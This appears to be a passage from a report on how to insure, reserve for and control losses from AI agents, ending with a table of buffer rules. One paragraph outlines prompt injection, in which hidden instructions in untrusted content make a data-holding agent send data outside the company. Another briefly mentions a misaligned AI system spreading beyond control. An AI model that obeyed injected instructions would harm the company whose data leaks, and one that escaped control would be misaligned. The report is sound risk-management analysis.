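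A drop in a model's accuracy over time comes close to meeting these conditions, and the insurer Munich Re has covered it since 2018. The conditions are not close to being met for an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send messages outside the company. An attacker can hide instructions in the content that make the agent send the data out. This weakness is part of the agent's design, so the frequency of losses depends on when attackers try to exploit it. Leung and colleagues conclude that controls have to come before coverage. Controls also have to come before a reserve, because a quantile estimated before attackers noticed the weakness would be far too low.

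For the worst harms, such as biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure or loss of control over AI, Trout and colleagues think ordinary insurance is not enough. They suggest a mutual insurer for leading developers, catastrophe bonds (whose investors lose money if a disaster happens), special liability rules and government backstops. These arrangements can spread a loss across society but can't undo it. Mehta points out that a central bank can rescue a failing banking system with cash, but nothing comparable exists for a misaligned AI system that has spread.

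A quantile is therefore a usable guide to harms that are fairly common, limited in size and possible to compensate, such as wrong refunds, deleted files or a few hours of lost service. It is a poor guide to attacks, failures at a provider that many companies share, and anything that could kill people. Data on those harms are still worth collecting because they can help prevent them. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims and used them to develop safer practices that helped to reduce deaths sharply.

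The officer with three incidents should probably use the predictive figure as the minimum buffer, provided a limit on loss size rules out the extreme tails, and spend any additional money on controls. Different incident records need different rules, and the cut-offs below are matters of judgement.

| State of the evidence | Rule for the buffer |
|---|---|
| Ten or more separate causes, limited losses, stable system, and defensible priors that agree within a factor of two | Let the predictive figure decide |
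| About three separate causes and limited losses | Use the predictive figure as a minimum and add amounts for named gaps |
| No incidents, but measured exposure and tested detection | Use a predictive incident count, with loss sizes from scenarios |
| No incidents and untested detection | Use a fixed floor and give no credit for the clean record |
| Possible heavy tails, or one fault that could hit most systems | Use scenarios and limits on exposure, and keep the calculation for information |
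| Harm that money can't repair | Require controls, and let the calculation stop a deployment but never approve one |
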